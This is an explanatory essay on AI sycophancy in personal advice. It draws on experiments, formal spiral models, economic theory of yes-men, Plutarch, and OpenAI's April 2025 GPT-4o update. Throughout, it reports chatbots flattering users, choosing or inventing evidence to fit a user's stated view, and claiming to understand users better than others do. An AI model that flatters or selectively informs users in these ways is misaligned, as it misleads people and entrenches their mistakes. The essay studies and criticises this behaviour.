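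On Goldman's account, a second friend's agreement adds something if that friend might have noticed a mistake the first one missed. The second friend could have been at the dinner, or could have thought of objections before agreeing. David Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle about dependent voices is not true in general. One possible exception is a guru whose followers chose him because he is usually right, so that their loyalty is some evidence of his reliability. This might apply to friends, who choose each other, but hardly to an assistant that agrees with every user.

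People often fail to make these distinctions. Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, had 240 Americans read invented news articles about Japan's economy. Some read one pessimistic article and four optimistic ones, each of which cited a different expert. Others read the same articles, except that the optimistic ones all cited the same expert. A third group read one article on each side. On a 100-point scale, people were 15 points more confident in the economy than this third group after reading four experts, and 13 points more confident after reading one expert cited four times. Most remembered the sources well, so they weren't simply failing to notice the repetition.

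People did better when asked whether a student had seen a bear at school. Four articles citing the same witness persuaded them little more than one article did. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that nobody can check by looking. Nobody can check the fairness of the woman's remark that way.

She knows she is talking to one assistant and may not mistake it for five friends, but repetition can affect people even when they know it comes from one source. In an experiment in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (Weaver, Garcia and colleagues, 2007), students read comments in favour of preserving open land in New Jersey and estimated what share of homeowners there agreed. They guessed 57% after one comment from one person, 66% after three comments from one person, and 72% after one comment each from three people. Two more comments from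 the same person therefore raised the estimate about three-fifths as much as comments from two more people. The pattern held among students who correctly remembered how many people had commented.

In *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, Enke and Zimmermann (2019) gave people overlapping sources of information and scored how much they double-counted, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The median score was 0.68 in the main version and 0.00 in a simpler version. People thus often double-count, but less when the problem is simpler, and they did so long before they had AI assistants.

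### How a rational person can spiral

The arithmetic so far treats each reply as only a verdict. Assistants also give reasons and facts, and which ones they give may depend on what the user has just told them. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models such a conversation mathematically. The user in the model is an ideal Bayesian, who updates her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

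Suppose that the woman is trying to decide whether her sister is selfish or considerate, and that her sister is in fact considerate. She starts at 50%. Each round of the conversation has four steps:

1. She states a view, choosing it in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% sure that her sister is selfish, there is a 70% chance that she says so.
2. The chatbot privately draws two pieces of evidence about the sister. Each has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth and a 40% chance of pointing the other way.
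3. The chatbot mentions one of them. At a certain rate, called its sycophancy rate, it picks whatever best supports the view she has just stated, and invents it if necessary. Otherwise it picks at random and reports truthfully.
4. She updates her beliefs as if the chatbot always picked at random and told the truth.

Each message changes her odds by a factor of 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. Twelve more messages against her sister than for her would take her from 50% to just over 99% sure that her sister is selfish. The chatbot only supports whatever she said last and isn't trying to convince her of this, but its support makes her more likely to repeat it.

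Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each of several sycophancy rates, and counted how often the user became at least 99% sure of the false view. This almost never happened with an impartial chatbot. It was significantly more common at a sycophancy rate of only 10%, and at 100% it happened in half the conversations. It happened less often with a chatbot that invented evidence at random, regardless of the user's view, so the harm came partly from how the sycophantic chatbot followed the user's view.

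In the simulations, a chatbot that could state only truths caused fewer spirals, but they still became more common as sycophancy rose. The settings above show why. When the woman says that her sister is selfish, there is a 64% chance (1 − 0.6²) that at least one of the two true facts points that way, and a fully sycophantic chatbot will mention it. When she says that her sister is considerate, the chatbot mentions a fact against the sister only if both facts count against her, which happens 16% of the time (0.4²). Most of the facts the woman hears will therefore count against her sister once she is more than about 71% sure that her sister is selfish. Hearing three more bad facts than good ones at the start is enough to take her past that point, after which true statements are more likely to deepen her mistake than to correct it.

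Chandra and colleagues also tested a user who knows how sycophantic chatbots choose their messages but not how often this one does it. She estimates its sycophancy rate from the conversation and discounts its messages to match. Spirals became much rarer, but at sycophancy rates of 10% to 50% they were still significantly more common than with an impartial chatbot. At these rates, repeated agreement could mean either that she is right or that the chatbot is flattering her, and she sometimes draws the wrong conclusion. At higher rates, the flattery became easy to detect and spirals declined. Limiting the chatbot to true statements made spirals more common for this user, probably because selected facts look more like honest evidence than inventions do.

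The paper's title makes this result sound more alarming than it is. If an ideal reasoner with an accurate picture of the chatbot is 99% sure of something, she should be wrong only about one time in a hundred. She can therefore become that sure of the false view in no more than about 1% of conversations, averaged over the sycophancy rates she considered possible. Spirals can be frequent only if the user wrongly believes that the chatbot is impartial. But as Chandra and colleagues point out, even a small percentage of a billion users is many people.

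Real conversations provide some support for the feedback loop in the model. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026) found that a model in which user and chatbot influenced each other fitted records of delusional chats better than one in which the chatbot had no influence on the user.

### Examples made to fit a theory

Chandra's user chooses between two views, but people often begin with a loose impression that fits several theories. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, consider someone who forms a theory from a first observation and tells an assistant about it. An unbiased assistant would reply with an example drawn from the world. A sycophantic one replies with the kind of example that the theory predicts. The user takes this for a new observation and updates:

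new belief in a theory ∝ P(example | theory) × old belief in the theory.

The theory gains support because it predicted the example, but the assistant chose the example to match the theory. Batista and Griffiths prove that, averaged over many such users, belief in each theory stays exactly the same. Suppose 100 women have similar dinners, and each gives a 60% chance to "my sister is selfish" and 40% to "something delayed her". If each mentions one theory with a probability that matches her belief in it, about 60 will mention the first and 40 the second. After hearing example after example that fits the theory she mentioned, each will be nearly certain of it, but none will have learned anything about her sister.

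Batista and Griffiths tested this with a version of a puzzle that the psychologist Peter Wason introduced in 1960. Wason showed people the numbers 2-4-6 and asked them to find the rule behind them. People who guessed "even numbers going up by two" usually tested it with a sequence like 8-10-12. Wason's rule was only that the numbers increased, so the sequence fitted, and people took that as confirmation of their narrower guess.

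In the new version, the rule was that all three numbers were even, and an AI (GPT-5.1) supplied the sequences. In each of three rounds, the 557 participants saw a sequence, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of five versions of the AI, four of which appear in the table.

| How the AI chose sequences | Found the rule | Change in confidence |
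|---|---|---|
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 points |
| To contradict the person's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 points |
| To fit the person's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 points |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 points |

People who received random examples found the rule five times as often as those who used the ordinary AI. Their confidence fell sharply, as it should when new examples keep contradicting their guesses. The ordinary AI had much the same effect as one told to confirm people's guesses. In the fifth version, the AI praised people's thinking but had no instructions about sequences, and 11.8% of people found the rule. The AI's choice of examples therefore seems to have mattered more than its compliments. People also did better with random examples than with constant contradiction, which suggests that the best alternative to a sycophantic adviser is one whose evidence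 doesn't depend on the user's opinion.

Some of the differences are less certain than they look in the table. The gap in discovery between confirming and contradicting examples could be due to chance. More people also dropped out of the random group, where 16% gave no final confidence rating, compared with 2% in the confirming group. But even if everyone missing from the random group had failed to find the rule, its discovery rate would still be roughly 25%.

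A greater limitation for comparing AI with friends is that no group worked with a human helper. A helpful person who hears "going up by two" might well offer 8-10-12, as Wason's participants did when they tested their own guesses. People also have little pride invested in number puzzles, so the experiment can't show how they respond to selected examples about a sister.

### What real users can do about it

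Real people have defences the models leave out or simplify. They can discount flattery, ask someone else, or come across facts the assistant never mentioned.

A warning seems to do little to help people discount flattery. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people discuss real quarrels with a sycophantic version of GPT-4o. Some saw a banner throughout the chat warning that the AI might agree with them even when they were wrong. They trusted the AI slightly less and thought it less objective than people who saw no banner, but the two groups felt about equally in the right and were about equally willing to make amends. The estimates allow for a reduction of up to a fifth of a standard deviation in feeling right, so the warning may have helped a little. These users fell further short of the ideal than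 Chandra's informed user, because they lowered their opinion of the adviser without clearly revising the conclusion it had supported.

That is not necessarily irrational, since a reply can contain arguments as well as a verdict. If the assistant points out that the father had asked everyone to be on time, the woman can judge for herself whether this is true and how much it matters. The reason can be worth something even from an adviser who always agrees. But she can't as easily judge what the assistant left out.

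In *What You See Is All There Is* (Enke, 2017), students had to estimate the average of six numbers but mostly saw numbers on the same side of 100 as their own. They knew the selection rule, so they could work out roughly what was missing. In one round, a student's own number was 130 and the others shown were 130, 150 and 110. A student who allowed for the two missing low numbers would estimate 110, and one who ignored them would estimate 130. The median answer was 128. Across all rounds, about 40% of students corrected for the missing numbers, while most ignored them completely.

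Enke found that drawing students' attention to the missing numbers led most of them to correct their estimates, but showing them other students' conflicting answers did not. This suggests that asking the woman what her sister would say about the dinner may help more than telling her someone else disagrees. The study also shows that selected truths can mislead people even when no AI is choosing them and nobody is flattering anyone.

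If the woman also asks an honest friend, the result depends on what she has already concluded from the assistant. Suppose the friend with the ratio of 1.6 disagrees with her. If she starts from the correct figure of 50%, her confidence should fall to 29%. But if she has counted the assistant's five agreements as agreement from five friends and reached 91%, the same objection lowers her confidence only to 81%. She is still confident that she was right, even though she gave the objection its proper weight.

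Asking other assistants is easier but may add less. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, give a formula for how likely a unanimous panel is to be right if its members err independently. If three advisers are each right 70% of the time, their unanimous answer is right about 93% of the time. But AI models tend to make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a multiple-choice question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found more overlap between models from the same developer, and also between more accurate models. These studies didn't test advice about quarrels, where there is the further problem that every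 assistant the woman asks will hear the same one-sided story from her.

Outside facts are probably the best defence. Chandra's user learns about the world only from the chatbot, whereas the woman's sister may ring to explain about the car. In the model, to stop a mistake from growing, someone already confident in it would need about 1.4 outside facts for every message from a fully sycophantic but truthful chatbot, and five if the chatbot invents evidence. This assumes that all facts are equally strong, but a garage bill for the car would be stronger evidence than most things an assistant can offer. Assistants can also supply useful facts. In the experiments reported in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, AI advice on average moved people away from their initial leanings, although the AI was measurably sycophantic.

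### Would a friend or a newspaper fit the models?

Chandra's model could describe a person as well as a machine. A friend who hears the woman's view, knows two things about her sister and mentions only the one that supports that view does what the truthful chatbot does. Chandra and colleagues suggest extending the model to bosses surrounded by yes-men and to teenagers who co-ruminate. The friend may have another motive for agreeing, but the model depends only on what the friend chooses to mention.

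A partisan newspaper fits less well. It can mislead readers about what it leaves out, but it prints the same stories even when one of them changes their mind. The loop returns if readers switch papers to match their changing views, though it then takes months instead of minutes. An assistant is more like the friend than the newspaper in this respect.

Batista and Griffiths argue that language models differ qualitatively from search engines and social media because they generate new material instead of selecting from what exists. But their proof requires only that the examples come from the user's theory, and a friend's anecdotes or the results of a one-sided search can meet that condition. An assistant can produce an example for almost any theory at any length, while a friend may run out of stories about the sister. This could make a spiral longer or more common, but the formal models give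 no reason to think it would be a new kind.

In one respect the woman can judge an assistant's agreement more easily than a friend's, because a friend would recognise the story if she retold it. With the assistant, she can turn off its memory, start a new conversation and describe the dinner as her sister would. If it now tells her the sister was right, she knows its earlier support was worth very little.

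## Does it matter that the assistant has no interests of its own?

When two sisters quarrel, an assistant loses nothing by siding with whichever one is telling it the story. A friend couldn't do that for long, because she will see both of them at Christmas.

The friend has other reasons to be careful about agreeing. If the quarrel continues, she will have to hear about it every week and decide which sister to invite to her own birthday. She may be fond of the woman's sister. If she tells the woman to stand firm and the family falls out for good, people may blame her. These concerns give her reasons to say "just ring her" when agreeing would be easier, though they don't make her wise or even honest.

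Because the friend has reasons to hold back, her support also means more. In *The Predictive Value of Empathy or Why We Devalue Empathy From AI*, the social psychologist Anat Perry (2026) similarly argues that people value empathy partly because it predicts how someone will treat them later, and that effort makes the prediction credible. In experiments that varied how much effort people seemed to have made, perceived human effort strongly predicted empathy, trust and support. A reply that an AI wrote, or merely edited, is a less convincing sign of effort.

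But a friend can make an effort because she cares, even if she is wrong. A friend who drives across town at midnight to take the woman's side has proved her loyalty, but she would probably have made the same drive if the woman had been at fault. The friend's agreement is evidence about the dinner only if she might have disagreed. Her fondness for the sister and her wish for a quiet Christmas both make disagreement more likely.

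### What flatterers want

A person's own interests can also lead them to agree. About 1,900 years ago, the Greek essayist Plutarch advised King Philopappus about flatterers in *Quomodo adulator ab amico internoscatur* ("How to tell a flatterer from a friend"). Plutarch was less concerned with poor hangers-on than with polished flatterers who win the confidence of powerful men.

Plutarch's flatterer has no character of his own. He studies with the scholar and drinks with the drunkard, changing shape like water poured from one vessel into another. Plutarch says he has no use for a friend who nods whenever he does, "for my shadow better performs that function". He recommends exposing a flatterer by pretending to change one's mind. If a man criticises an acquaintance, the flatterer will say he took a dislike to him long ago, but if the man later praises the acquaintance, the flatterer will be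 delighted to hear it.

The woman runs the same test when she retells the dinner as her sister would. DeepSeek often failed this test when Klem and Peters tried it. Plutarch's flatterer also fakes frankness, adding a little harshness as a cook adds something bitter to a sweet dish. An assistant has much the same effect when it tells the woman, "I'll be blunt: you're too hard on yourself."

The comparison with Plutarch's flatterer fails on motive. The flatterer joins the hunt because he wants something from the huntsman, and he doesn't care about the quarry. He also wants to get rid of his rivals, and Plutarch compares him to a man who painted some cockerels badly and told his servant to keep real ones away from the picture. An assistant gains nothing for itself if the woman's friends stop calling. In the records of delusional conversations, some chatbots claimed to understand users better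 than other people did, but a model can produce that claim without planning to isolate anyone.

Du and colleagues therefore distinguish human flattery, which is deliberate and serves the flatterer, from AI sycophancy, which emerges from training data, training objectives and design choices. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) proposes dropping the word "sycophant" for AI and keeping it for those who can have motives, including the developers and executives behind an assistant. The word originally meant a malicious accuser who used the courts for personal gain.

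### Why subordinates report what the boss expects

Flattery can arise without scheming. In *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993), the economist Canice Prendergast shows how a firm can produce it by trying to reward hard work. The economist Robin Hanson explains the model step by step in *Why Yes Men*, on Overcoming Bias.

A boss needs to know some number, such as the best price for a new product, but has only a rough estimate. An employee can get a better estimate by doing research, and the more research, the more accurate the estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true number, the boss can't pay for accuracy directly, and can only pay more when the employee's figure is close to the rough estimate. This does encourage research, because both people are estimating the same number, so a careful figure will usually be closer to the boss's than a careless one.

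If the employee can find out what the boss thinks, the report that pays best is the employee's best guess at the boss's opinion, which may differ from their best guess at the truth. Suppose the research points to a price of £80 while the boss favours £100.

| What the employee knows about the boss's opinion | Report that pays best | Honest best estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | £80 | £80 |
| A rumour that the boss favours £100 | £90 | £82.50 |
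| The boss's exact figure | £100 | £85 |

The middle row assumes that the rumour is as good a guide to the boss's opinion as the employee's research. The last column assumes that the boss's errors have three times the variance of the employee's. Some deference is reasonable, because the boss's view contains information too, but the payment scheme rewards far more of it than that information justifies. An employee who knows the boss's exact figure will repeat it, which wastes the research.

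Prendergast concludes that firms may do better to give up incentive pay so that workers have no reason to distort what they know. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, reply that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. Hanson objects that if Prendergast's model fully explained yes-men, bosses would hide their opinions until the work was done, but bosses with yes-men usually announce them. He suggests that these bosses want to show dominance, or that their own superiors judge them by how well their staff agree with them.

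Self-interest can also make people disagree too much. Kim and Ryu argue in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that someone may defy an instruction in order to look talented, because defiance suggests that they have good information of their own.

An adviser with nothing to gain should avoid both distortions. Plutarch thought criticism was hardest to resist when the critic clearly left his own grievances out of it. The woman's friend may still be cross about a forgotten birthday, and the woman may suspect that her friend is siding with the sister because of it. An assistant has no such grievance, so its criticism could be easier to accept as well as more honest.

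### Where the motive went

Preference training puts a model in much the same position as Prendergast's employee. People who compare two replies about a family quarrel can't check which is right, so their choices partly reflect their own opinions. The user also states her opinion in her first message, so the model doesn't have to pick it up from rumour. Prendergast's employee conforms for money, but any process that makes opinion-matching answers more common will have a similar effect. Having no wants therefore doesn't prevent an assistant from conforming, and it removes some of the reasons a friend would have for stopping.

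Even if an assistant has no interests of its own, the company that builds it does. In two experiments by Cheng and colleagues, people who received agreeing replies rated themselves 13% more likely to return with similar questions than people who received disapproving ones. Across all three experiments, people also rated the agreeing replies about 9% to 15% higher in quality. Cheng and colleagues conclude that developers have little incentive to reduce sycophancy, because it encourages people to adopt and use their products.

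*User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), a study of users' posts, found a widespread belief that OpenAI made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose, to keep people engaged, attract subscribers and avoid liability. The posts don't show what the company intended, though.

On this view the assistant is like Plutarch's flatterer, except that the motive belongs to the company behind it. A clothes shop could do something similar by hiring only people who sincerely admire every outfit. The staff would have no reason to flatter anyone, but the shop would still profit from their admiration.

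*AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation* (2026) proposes treating the problem as one of loyalty, like a trustee's duty to put a client's interests first. Under this approach, a developer could not let its interest in engagement shape an assistant's replies at the user's expense, and independent reviewers would check the assistant's training against users' interests. The paper notes that users can't easily detect the problem because each reply may look helpful on its own.

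The head-office argument is partly right, but a company's motive is much less specific than a flatterer's. Nobody at OpenAI gains if the woman refuses to forgive her sister. The company profits when she comes back, and it would profit just as much if she came back for honest advice. So the argument depends on flattery bringing users back more than honesty does, which nobody has shown over months of use. Cheng and colleagues measured intentions after a single conversation, and they compared sycophantic replies with disapproving ones. Yu and Rau found that people trusted neutral or mildly supportive replies more than sycophantic ones.

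Companies also have something to lose. *Position* (2026), a paper arguing for models that serve users' well-being, warns that chasing short-term approval can undermine trust. Companies can also be sued, which rarely happens to a friend who gives bad personal advice. Cheng and colleagues cite coverage of a lawsuit brought against OpenAI after a teenager's suicide.

Perry doubts that this is enough. In a comment quoted in Neuroscience News' *How AI “Sycophancy” Warps Human Judgment*, she writes that solutions are unlikely to "arise organically from current market incentives", because measures of engagement don't naturally align with users' long-term development. She is probably right about mild flattery. Companies have reason to remove flattery that users notice and dislike, because they fear losing trust, and to prevent serious harm, because they fear lawsuits. Neither fear gives them much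 reason to remove flattery that users enjoy and that does nothing worse than prolong a quarrel.

### One update, 500 million users

The GPT-4o update of April 2025 shows these incentives at work. OpenAI says its automated tests of the new version generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but they did not specifically flag sycophancy, and the company had no pre-release test for it. OpenAI chose to follow the users' ratings over the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

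The update reached users on Thursday 24 and Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. It also said 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

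OpenAI has an interest in presenting this as an honest mistake, but its account is still fairly damaging. The company admits that it released the model because users liked it, despite its own testers' doubts. That is close to the incentive Cheng and colleagues describe, and it produced a flattering model without anyone deciding to flatter the public. The quick withdrawal supports the other side, because the company acted against flattery once it became obvious. OpenAI also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to block a launch over a model's behaviour even when user trials look good.

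A company can make an assistant used by 500 million people more flattering on a Thursday and reverse the change by Tuesday, but nobody can change that many people's friends at once. Friends also err in different directions, some too loyal and others too harsh, whereas an update can push everyone's adviser the same way. Users may not know that this has happened. OpenAI had expected its update to be subtle and did not announce it in advance, so someone who had received candid advice a week earlier had no warning that the next answer would come from a more flattering model.

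Central control can also improve advice. When Anthropic halved sycophancy in its model's relationship guidance, everyone who used the new version could benefit, whereas persuading that many friends to be a little franker would be impractical.

Central influence over advice is older than AI assistants. A newspaper owner can change the paper's politics overnight, and a church can send new guidance to all its priests. But the newspaper prints the same article for everyone, and the priest knows the parishioner and can use his own judgement. An update to an assistant changes the private advice a user gets about a particular sister, with no one in between who can use their own judgement. OpenAI wrote of its responsibility to "so many people depending on a single system for guidance".

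### The case for friction

In her commentary *In defense of social friction* (2026), published in *Science* alongside the paper by Cheng and colleagues, Perry argues that people learn how to live with others partly because others push back. She told *Scientific American* that friction does not feel good, "but we learn from it", and that people who receive distorted feedback become worse at navigating the social world. After the woman's remark at the birthday dinner, the guests fell silent and the sister stopped calling. The woman could learn from those reactions because they came from people affected by what she had said.

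If Perry is right, even an honest assistant can't fully replace that experience. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) distinguishes sycophancy from unconditional amiability, which is warmth that continues even when the assistant corrects a mistake or declines a request. The woman could snap at a perfectly truthful assistant and get a courteous answer that her sister wouldn't give.

Gu, Chen and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Why sycophantic LLMs may imperil interactive norms between humans* that habits from conversations with sycophantic AI could carry over into dealings with people, which they call norm leakage. They point out that human manners developed among people who could reciprocate and hold one another to account, while talking with an AI has few consequences. The evidence for leakage so far concerns short-term effects. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, agreement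 from an AI did not measurably reduce intellectual humility, but the trial did not measure social skill directly.

Friction can also be cruel or useless. A teenager whose family mocks all their opinions may learn only to stop voicing them. Plutarch disliked flatterers, but he also thought it shameful to "cause pain without profit" and warned that badly timed blame drives people towards flatterers. Harsh friends may therefore be one reason people turn to agreeable assistants.

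When people push back, they also do so for their own interests, which may have little to do with who is right. The woman's friend might urge her to apologise only because the friend wants both sisters at her party. People probably learn something useful from an objection when it is sound and they can bear to hear it.

Developers could try to make assistants raise objections without being cruel. Du and colleagues propose "critical prompting", in which an assistant asks questions such as "Could there be another explanation?" even while it agrees. They predict that this would reduce the harm from sycophancy but haven't tested it. An article from the University of Notre Dame (2026) argues for building friction into assistants, and describes tools such as Discurso.ai, which lets people practise negotiating and gives them feedback. An assistant could play the sister while the woman rehearses an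 apology. But she could stop the rehearsal as soon as it hurt, which would be harder to do in a conversation with her sister.

### Is a listener with interests the missing check?

A listener's own interests may well be the check the assistant lacks, but that depends on which interests count. If the check is a listener who would also be harmed by the user's mistakes, plenty of human company lacks it too, including the pen friend abroad.

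A listener with any interests of their own could instead serve as the check. Unlike the assistant, everyone who can answer back has such interests. Even a paid flatterer needs his patron to stay rich. These interests don't guarantee an objection, but they give each person a reason that might eventually lead to one.

The assistant does have substitutes for interests of its own. Developers train models to object to some of what users say, and their companies have reputations and money to lose. Since even a faint version of the check is enough, the test is not met if read strictly. But the substitutes are weakest in cases like the woman's. OpenAI withdrew its update after the flattery had become obvious across a huge number of conversations. The company loses nothing when an assistant is slightly too kind about one remark at one dinner, whereas the same kindness could leave her friend with an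 awkward Christmas.

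## Does AI advice push people further in the direction they already lean?

An assistant that is too kind about the woman's remark is probably worse for her than a frank one, but asking it may still be better than asking nobody. On her own, she might lie awake thinking of more reasons to blame her sister, whereas even a flattering assistant might mention that people are sometimes late for good reasons.

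To find out whether AI advice is worse than no advice, researchers need a comparison group that uses no AI. Comparing a more sycophantic assistant with a less sycophantic one tests only whether more sycophancy is worse. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the woman would be 70% sure she was right if she asked nobody, 60% sure after talking to an ordinary assistant, and 70% sure after talking to a very sycophantic one. A researcher who compared only the two assistants would correctly find that the extra sycophancy made her 10 points surer, but would miss that neither assistant left her surer than she would have been on her own.

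Most of the experiments on personal problems compared one chatbot with another. This is true of the quarrel experiments by Cheng and colleagues and of the main results of the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues.

### Thirty decisions, with and without a chatbot

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, the economists John Conlon and Peter Schwardmann included the missing group. They gave 1,510 American adults ten tasks each, drawn at random from 30 that other researchers had put together. For example, participants divided $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, decided how much of $3 to send to a stranger, or estimated somebody's tax bill. Most tasks could affect what they earned.

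After reading a task, participants indicated which way they were leaning, such as towards sending the stranger "little or nothing" or "a substantial amount". They then either decided straight away or first talked for about three minutes to an ordinary chatbot or to one with an extra instruction to help them "feel confident in the way they're leaning". The opening message told the chatbot which way the person leaned. Each participant did some tasks under each of the three conditions, in random order.

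The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for and against the choices, and had an AI model check which ones came up in each conversation. On average, 62% of the considerations that the ordinary chatbot raised supported the person's leaning, and 38% opposed it. The chatbot also tended to agree with people and flatter them in all 30 tasks.

To see whether this pushed people further in the direction they already leaned, the researchers compared the average choices of people who had leaned opposite ways:

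change in polarization = gap between the two groups after a chat − gap without a chat.

If people follow an agreeable chatbot further in the direction they already lean, the gap grows. The table gives the gaps in standard deviations. The last column shows the same calculation for people's confidence about which side of a midpoint the best choice was on.

| Before deciding | Arguments supporting the person's leaning | Gap in choices | Gap in confidence |
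|---|---|---|---|
| No chat | – | 1.03 | 0.80 |
| Ordinary chatbot | 62% | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| More sycophantic chatbot | 77% | 1.00 | 0.92 |

The ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap in choices by 0.22 standard deviations, or about a fifth. If cautious and adventurous investors would have been $100 apart on their own, they would be about $79 apart after talking to it. The more sycophantic chatbot left the gap about the same as with no chat. The extra sycophancy therefore had a harmful effect on choices compared with an ordinary chatbot, but not compared with no chatbot.

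One task shows how this could happen. Three strangers each had $3 and could put any of it into a shared fund, which the researchers multiplied by 1.2 and split equally. The ordinary chatbot told one participant who leaned towards contributing little that holding back was tempting, but that the fund would shrink if everyone did so. This participant contributed $1.61. Another participant with the same leaning told the more sycophantic chatbot that they had found people ungenerous in the past. It called this experience "a valuable guide", and the participant contributed nothing. Two cases are very weak evidence, but the chatbots' replies typically differed in this way.

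### How much the result covers

The estimated gap shrank in 25 of the 30 tasks, and in ten of them the change was at least marginally significant. It widened by a similar standard in only one task, naming a price for two bags of coffee. With 30 tasks, chance alone could easily produce one such result.

However, the figure of 0.22 probably overstates the effect. In three tasks, people could choose only between two options. Someone who leans towards cooperating and then cooperates can't move any further in that direction, so any change of mind, even a random one, brings the two groups closer. When Conlon and Schwardmann replaced the choices in those tasks with people's certainty about them, the overall effect fell to 0.14, which is still a clear effect in the opposite direction to the one people fear.

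The eight moral tasks, such as deciding how much of a contest winner's prize to give the loser, are the most like a family quarrel. With the same adjustment, the gap narrowed by only 0.07 standard deviations in these tasks, which could well be chance, compared with 0.16 in the others. The difference between the two could also be chance, so the experiment doesn't show that moral decisions are an exception, but it provides only weak evidence that AI advice moderates them.

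Making people's choices more similar isn't always an improvement, either. Someone who sends a stranger the whole $3 and someone who sends nothing may both be doing what they want. In the seven tasks with a correct answer, though, people's errors were 0.12 standard deviations smaller after they talked to the ordinary chatbot, so it did help them.

### Why a flattering chatbot could moderate people

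Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that the useful information in the advice outweighed the flattery. A person who leans towards the savings account has probably already thought about losing money. Hearing about that risk again adds little, but the point that the stock fund might earn more could be new to them. A chatbot can therefore give more arguments for someone's leaning than against it and still move them the other way.

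People moved towards the middle after talking to the ordinary chatbot, which gave about 1.6 supporting arguments for every opposing one. They hardly moved after talking to the more sycophantic chatbot, which gave about 3.4. This suggests that each unfamiliar, opposing argument carried roughly three times the weight of a supporting one. The estimate is only a rough illustration, because it assumes that nothing except the balance of arguments mattered.

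The researchers also suggest that mild flattery could make people more open to criticism, or that people could allow for flattery as they do when reading an advertisement. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities from the effect of new information. But people who named sycophancy as a drawback of AI moved as much as people who didn't, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that wary users were correcting for it.

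AI advice may also pull people towards common opinion. Semafor's *AI flattery makes you meaner, study finds* (2026) mentions an argument by the *Financial Times*' data editor that AIs steer users towards mainstream consensus and expert judgment. If people with opposite leanings both hear the mainstream view, they will end up closer together. Hearing the mainstream view would usually help with a tax bill, but it might not help someone whose unusual opinion is correct.

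Having time to think during the chat is an unlikely explanation for people's more moderate choices. Chats with the more sycophantic chatbot lasted just as long but didn't have this effect, and tasks that people took longer over didn't show more narrowing. A group that spent three minutes thinking alone would have settled the question, but the study didn't include one.

The results also varied by model. Under ordinary instructions, GPT-5.2 narrowed the gap by 0.26 standard deviations and the older GPT-4o by 0.17, though that difference could be due to chance. Under the sycophantic instruction, GPT-4o still narrowed the gap by 0.12, but GPT-5.2 did not narrow it. Newer models may be better both at giving useful counterarguments and at withholding them when a developer asks for agreement.

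### What the experts expected

Before publishing, Conlon and Schwardmann described the experiment to 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields and asked them to predict the results. About 85% correctly predicted that the chatbot would be sycophantic. But 82.3% expected it to push people's choices further apart, and only six researchers correctly predicted both that the chatbot would bring those choices closer together and that sycophancy would work against this.

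The experts probably went wrong by equating sycophantic text with a harmful effect. Most research on the subject had measured what models write, and from that alone it is natural to assume that people who hear mostly agreement will become more extreme.

The result would matter less if the ordinary chatbot in the experiment were unusually restrained, so the researchers sent the same opening messages to 54 other models from eight companies. All of them gave more supporting than opposing arguments. About two-thirds were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot, and none was as sycophantic as the boosted one.

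That comparison covers only first replies about decision tasks, whereas nearly all the failures that Pulipaka and colleagues recorded came later in the conversation.

People who used AI at least weekly moved towards the middle more than people who used it less often (0.29 against 0.07 standard deviations). This is mildly reassuring about heavy users, though they may differ in other ways, such as asking better questions.

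### Political opinions

Choosing between a savings account and a stock fund reveals little about a person, but people often care a great deal about their views on guns or abortion. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments on such views, with 3,285 participants in total.

Hedrih (2026) describes the experiments in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans rated their support for gun control and their certainty about it before and after a short conversation with GPT-4o. The researchers gave the model no special instructions for one group, told it to validate participants' views for a second, and told it to question those views for a third. A control group talked to it about owning cats and dogs. The second experiment, with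 1,019 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

The control group talked to an AI about topics other than politics, so it shows roughly what people would have thought without AI advice on the subject. *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'* (Iyer, 2025) reports that, compared with that group, people who talked to the agreeing chatbot became 2.68 percentage points more extreme and 4.04 points more certain. The disagreeing chatbot made people 2.28 points less extreme. GPT-4o without special instructions did not significantly increase extremity, although the researchers had expected it to.

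These changes are small, but they came from a few minutes of conversation on subjects that most participants must have heard about for years. Participants gave their second ratings soon after the chat, so the ratings don't show how long the changes last.

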